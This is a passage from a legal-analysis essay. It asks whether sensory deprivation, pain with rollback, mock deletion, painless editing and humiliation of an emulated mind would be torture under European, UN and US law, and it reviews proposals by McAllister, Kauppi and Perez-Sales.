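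The main obstacle to a finding of torture at the European Court is *Ramirez Sanchez v France* (2006), in which the judges called total sensory and social isolation inhuman treatment. But they were considering how a prison may hold a dangerous convict, not an interrogator who cuts off a prisoner's senses to make him talk. The UK Supreme Court also said in *McQuillan* that the five techniques would probably be torture by modern standards, which supports the same finding here. The emulated mind endures more complete deprivation, for much longer, than the prisoners subjected to those techniques, though it isn't forced to stand against a wall. The European Court should probably find torture, but that would go beyond its existing cases.

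The argument is weaker under the stricter 1978 test, though a month of total deprivation that ended in psychosis might have been enough.

Human evidence is an imperfect guide to this case. A prisoner in a dark, silent cell can still feel his breathing and the floor beneath him, so his deprivation is never as complete as the mind's. But a mind that receives no bodily signals might also panic less than he does. Because of the apathy, the mind might feel less by the third week than it did in the first, even though the damage to it was greater. A judge who considered only how bad the mind felt on the last day would badly underestimate the severity of the treatment as a whole.

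In the United States, a prosecutor would first have to show that the mental harm had one of the causes listed in the torture statute. The list, as published by govinfo, includes "procedures calculated to disrupt profoundly the senses or the personality", and removing all of an emulated mind's senses would almost certainly disrupt them profoundly.

"Prolonged mental harm" would be harder to prove. The Justice Department's 2004 opinion treated it as a separate element, which a prosecutor must prove in every case of mental torture in addition to one of the listed acts. Riggs (2020) objects that no act could then be psychological torture in itself, however damaging it is by nature. The statute gives this objection some support, because it refers to "the prolonged mental harm caused by" the listed acts, as if the harm normally followed. But it also defines severe mental suffering as that harm,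 so a court could at most presume the harm until the defence showed otherwise. That presumption would be reasonable for a mind that had spent weeks hallucinating.

### An hour of pain, with and without a rollback

Under the 1978 test, "intense" pain alone would not have counted as torture. An hour of burning might well have been worse than anything the European Court considered in that case, but the judges set no benchmark, so it is uncertain whether it would have qualified.

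Today the case would be much easier. The Court has found electric shocks and beatings on the soles of the feet to be torture, and it has inferred suffering from what officers did. An hour is short compared with the several days in *Selmouni v France* (1999), but Article 3 sets no minimum duration, and few people would doubt that an hour of burning is severe. The state's best defence would be to deny that the emulated mind felt pain.

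The rollback changes nothing under the 1978 test or the UN report, because both concern the suffering itself and neither depends on lasting effects. Under the Court's present test, the state could point out that no lasting effects remain. This is a poor argument when the state itself erased them, but it is enough to make it arguable whether the treatment was torture.

In the United States, the rollback would matter only if the court classed simulated pain as mental, since the statute requires prolonged harm only for mental suffering. The prosecutor would then have to argue that the officers had disrupted the mind's senses, because the clause on inflicting pain covers only "severe physical pain". He would also have to prove prolonged harm to a mind that the officers had restored to perfect health. This would be difficult even on Riggs's view, because the defence could rebut any presumption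 of harm by comparing the restored mind with the saved copy.

The officers would have a further defence if the pain counted as mental. The statute covers only acts "specifically intended" to inflict severe pain or suffering. If the officers had planned the rollback from the start, they could say they never intended any prolonged harm. In *Mental Torture*, Luban and Shue criticise American law for excluding mental torture committed without the intention of causing long-lasting harm. A planned rollback would be an extreme example. An officer who saved a copy before burning the mind's hand would be in a better legal position than one who did not, although both had caused the same pain.

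### Is deletion death if a backup exists?

The staged deletion is a mock execution. The mind does not know it has a backup, so the backup makes the deletion no less frightening, just as an unloaded gun is no less frightening to a prisoner who thinks it is loaded. Torture survivors have rated mock executions as distressing as electric shocks, and according to the UN Human Rights Council's report, prolonged fear can be more agonising than the feared event.

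*Al Nashiri v Poland* (2014) did not settle whether a mock execution is torture by itself, and in *Gäfgen v Germany* (2010) the European Court found that threatening someone with pain for ten minutes was inhuman treatment but not torture. A countdown might be shorter than that, but the officers would be threatening death, without the excuse of trying to save a child. The longer they kept the mind waiting, the stronger the case for calling it torture would be. Under the 1978 test, even a long countdown would probably not count as torture.

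A court applying the American statute would have to consider what death means for software, because one of the statute's listed causes is "the threat of imminent death". The officers could argue that they never threatened death, because they had a backup and knew the mind would not be lost. This argument should fail because a threat depends on what the victim hears and believes. If secretly knowing that the danger was false were a defence, threatening someone with a gun known to be unloaded could never be torture.

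Their other argument is that deleting a program kills nothing, since no heart stops beating. Kauppi (2021) writes in *The Use of “Uploaded Mind” Personality Constructs for Declarations of Intent* that an uploaded copy cannot be considered alive by any medical, legal or philosophical standard, which would help their case. But if a court has already accepted that the mind is a person, it would be odd to hold that this person can permanently cease to exist but cannot die. The officers threatened to end the mind for good, and "death" is the ordinary word for that. The prosecutor would still have to prove prolonged harm, so the verdict remains arguable.

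The backup matters more if the officers really delete the running mind and later start the saved copy. On one view, a person survives as long as some later mind has his memories and character. Deletion would then resemble amnesia. Losing the hour since the backup would be bad but not fatal, while many people would call losing ten years a partial death. On another view, each running mind is a separate individual, so the deleted mind has died and its replacement wrongly remembers being the same person.

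Suppose the officers start the backup before they delete the original, so that both minds are running at once. They tell the original that they are about to delete it. It can see that its copy is safe and well, but this would probably not reassure it. Its reaction is some evidence for treating each running mind separately, and it suggests that a backup does not make deletion harmless. Someone who holds the first view could reply that the original's fear is natural but mistaken, since it will lose only what has happened since the save. Humans evolved to fear the end of their experience, and an emulation would inherit that fear whether or not it made sense.

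A court deciding on torture can mostly avoid this dispute. The terror beforehand is just as bad whether or not deletion is killing, though if it is, officers who really delete the victim have also committed another very serious wrong. American law covers a threat to delete a running copy of the victim whether the copy is the victim himself or another person, because the statute applies both to threats to kill the victim and to threats to kill someone else.

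The court could not avoid the dispute if the mind knew about the backup. Suppose the officers say truthfully, "We will delete you now and restore you tomorrow." A mind that expects to wake up may be calm, while one that expects to die and be replaced may be terrified. Under the European and UN tests, a tribunal can handle this by considering how the particular victim felt. An American court would have to decide whether the officers had threatened death at all, without any help from the statute's definition.

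### Painless editing

Tests of felt suffering and tests of objective harm give different results for the painless editing. Under either version of the European test, it would probably not be torture, however shocking it was, because a mind that feels nothing unpleasant does not endure "very serious and cruel suffering". If the officers warned the mind beforehand, its dread might be severe, but then the torture would be the warning rather than the edit.

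The edit fits Melzer's idea of objectively inflicted mental harm almost perfectly, because the officers have profoundly changed the mind's identity and taken away its autonomy. The verdict on his test is therefore "clear", although his reading strains the wording of the Convention Against Torture.

The American statute is narrow for mock executions but might be wider than the European test here. Removing a prisoner's loyalties is obviously a procedure "calculated to disrupt profoundly" his personality. The statute also requires prolonged mental harm, but it contains no explicit requirement that the victim feel it. A permanent edit is certainly prolonged. It is less obviously harmful, since a psychiatrist might examine the edited mind and find it calm, sensible and content. But a person who is happy after a serious brain injury has still been harmed, and the best answer is that a prisoner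 who can no longer refuse his captors has likewise lost an important capacity, even if he does not miss it.

The defence would reply that the whole definition explains the phrase "severe mental pain or suffering", and that Congress can hardly have been thinking of a contented victim. The handbook chapter *Psychological torture* summarises Luban and Shue's work in terms that could support either side. The summary lists "loss of personality" as an example of mental suffering, along with despair, terror and loneliness. But it also defines mental torture as causing severe mental pain or suffering, so it does not clearly cover a loss that the victim never notices.

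Luban and Shue describe the specific evil of mental torture as the merciless attempt to break down and occupy the victim's personality. Editing an emulated mind would do this more completely than any human interrogator could. If Luban and Shue are right, the officers in this case have done the worst part of what torturers do without causing the suffering that the legal definition of torture requires.

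### An hour of humiliation

An hour on display would be degrading treatment under the European tests, and none of the causes in the American statute covers it. Of the four, only the UN report leaves room to argue that it is torture. Melzer thought that humiliation can be torture, and his examples include exposing intimate details of someone's life and circulating recordings of the victim. But he linked severe suffering to "systematic and prolonged" violations of dignity, and one hour is not prolonged.

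The officers could change this by keeping a recording. Perez-Sales lists a permanent digital record among the sources of severe suffering, and associates such public debasement with shame, isolation and suicide attempts. If the mind knew that strangers could replay its memories forever, its distress could continue long after the hour ended. Replaying private memories is also more intrusive than anything captors can do to a human prisoner, who can keep his thoughts to himself. Both facts would strengthen the case, but a court would still need evidence that this victim suffered severely and was not just badly embarrassed.

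### Is suffering severe enough when it can achieve the torturer's purpose?

The widest range of treatments would count as torture under the UN report, partly because Melzer linked severity to whether the suffering could achieve the torturer's purpose. This link makes some sense for human prisoners, because an interrogator has few ways around a prisoner's refusal to talk, and suffering bad enough to break a determined adult is usually severe by any standard.

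This connection breaks down if the officers can read or edit the mind. They could copy the information out of its memory, or remove its wish to keep silent, and they would need no suffering at all to achieve their purpose. A court that applied Melzer's standard literally could then go wrong in two opposite ways:

- It could look for as much suffering as the purpose required. Since the purpose required none, a moment of irritation would be severe enough.
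- It could look for suffering that actually helped to achieve the purpose. If the officers had already copied the answer from the mind's memory and then burned its hand for an hour to make it confirm what they knew, the burning would have achieved almost nothing, and the court would have to call it mild.

Monitoring causes a similar problem. Perez-Sales warns that interrogators could use real-time physiological monitoring to adjust a detainee's stress and learn when he is most vulnerable. Officers who could inspect an emulated mind directly might do this far more precisely. They could wait until it was lonely and discouraged, then frighten it just enough to make it talk. They would achieve their purpose with fear no worse than what many people feel before an operation.

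Judges could instead consider whether suffering of this kind could break a similar prisoner whom nobody can read or edit. An hour of burning could break most people, so it would be severe even if the officers didn't need it. But judges would then have to estimate how bad the burning was before they could say whether it would break anyone. The officers' purpose would add little to that estimate and would work better as a separate element of torture, as it is in Article 1 of the Convention Against Torture.

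The standard does not cover reading a mind when this causes no suffering. Such cases rarely arise for human prisoners at present. Perez-Sales notes that lie detection by brain scan or by measuring electrical brain activity has not gained general scientific or legal acceptance. He calls the coercive use of such technology an attack on mental privacy and cognitive liberty. That seems to describe the wrong better than "torture" does. If officers copied an emulated mind's memories while it slept, they would gravely invade its privacy, but it would wake with its character and abilities unchanged, so even Melzer's idea of objective harm would not easily cover the copying.

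These problems affect only some of the purposes in Article 1. An officer who wants to punish or intimidate a mind cannot achieve this by reading it painlessly, because he wants it to suffer or be afraid. They arise when he wants information, a confession or obedience, because he can use a machine to get all of these without the victim's cooperation.

### What legal writers have proposed

Much of the writing on torture and machines concerns machines that hurt people. McAllister (2017), in *Stranger Than Science Fiction*, proposes an additional protocol to the Convention Against Torture that would ban torture by autonomous robots. She worries that states will use robots as interrogators and then avoid responsibility when the robots commit torture. The CIA tried automated interrogation as early as 1983, with a simple program called Analiza that questioned a human subject, probed for his vulnerabilities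 and recorded the topics covered.

Article 1 requires someone to inflict the suffering intentionally. McAllister argues that philosophers may never agree whether a robot can intend anything, and that its designers and commanders could blame a malfunction. Her proposed protocol would therefore define torture by conduct instead of intent and hold people responsible for harm they could have foreseen. It would also cover the use of a robot's presence as a threat, and require states to meet again as the technology changed.

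McAllister's proposal would do little for an emulated victim. She recommends that the protocol refer expressly to humans rather than to supposedly unique human abilities, because machines keep acquiring those abilities. That is sound advice for keeping human perpetrators responsible, which is her aim. But if the drafters described victims the same way, they might exclude an emulated mind that could think and suffer like a person because it was not biologically human. She also sees people's growing empathy for robots mainly as a danger, because it could encourage them to believe that robots have their own intentions and so let the humans behind the robots escape blame.

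Two of McAllister's ideas could still be useful. Requiring states to meet regularly would let them reconsider who counts as a victim, without having to guess now what emulations will be like. A definition based on conduct could name acts such as cutting off all of a mind's senses or pretending to delete it, so judges would have less need to measure suffering. However, she suggests replacing the requirement of intent, not the requirement of suffering, so her protocol would not settle whether painless editing is torture.

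Kauppi comes closer to addressing emulated victims, although his master's thesis is mostly about whether an uploaded mind could sign contracts for its owner under Finnish law. He points out that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does not define "human". If human rights exist to protect conscious human experience from undue suffering, he sees no obvious reason why they should not protect the same experience in a computer, where the suffering would be just as real to whoever felt it.

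Kauppi does not draw this argument's conclusion, because he also holds that a copy would have to be alive to have human rights. He suggests that it might instead deserve the kind of dignified treatment that the law gives to embryos and corpses. That protection would be far too weak for a conscious mind, because rules on respect for the dead protect a body from insult but do not treat it as something that can be tortured.

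To avoid conflicts with human rights, he recommends that such a system should not be both conscious and able to learn independently, partly to prevent "rebellious tendencies". This is an ordinary safety measure for a tool with no inner life, but applied to a conscious emulation it would resemble what the officers do in the editing case, except that the designers would do it before the mind could object.

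Perez-Sales is concerned with human victims too. He thinks existing human rights law remains relevant to coercion by technology but needs clearer standards, above all for deciding who is responsible when a ministry, a software supplier and a data broker are all involved. The European Union's AI Act, which he also surveys, prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques likely to cause significant harm. The Act is meant to protect people from AI systems, so a court might well see an emulated mind as a dangerous system rather than a person it protects.

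The most useful existing text for protecting emulated minds is probably the sentence in the Inter-American torture convention on painless methods of destroying a personality. A protocol to the Convention Against Torture could borrow that sentence so that its definition of torture covers painless editing without stretching the word "suffering". The protocol could also state that "person" includes an emulated mind, that courts should measure duration in subjective time, and that rolling the mind back to an earlier state is no defence.

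The borrowed sentence would need an exception for changes that a mind has freely requested, such as the removal of a phobia. Officers could easily abuse this exception by editing the mind until it asked for everything else they wanted to do, so the protocol would have to ignore any consent the mind gave after its captors gained control of it.
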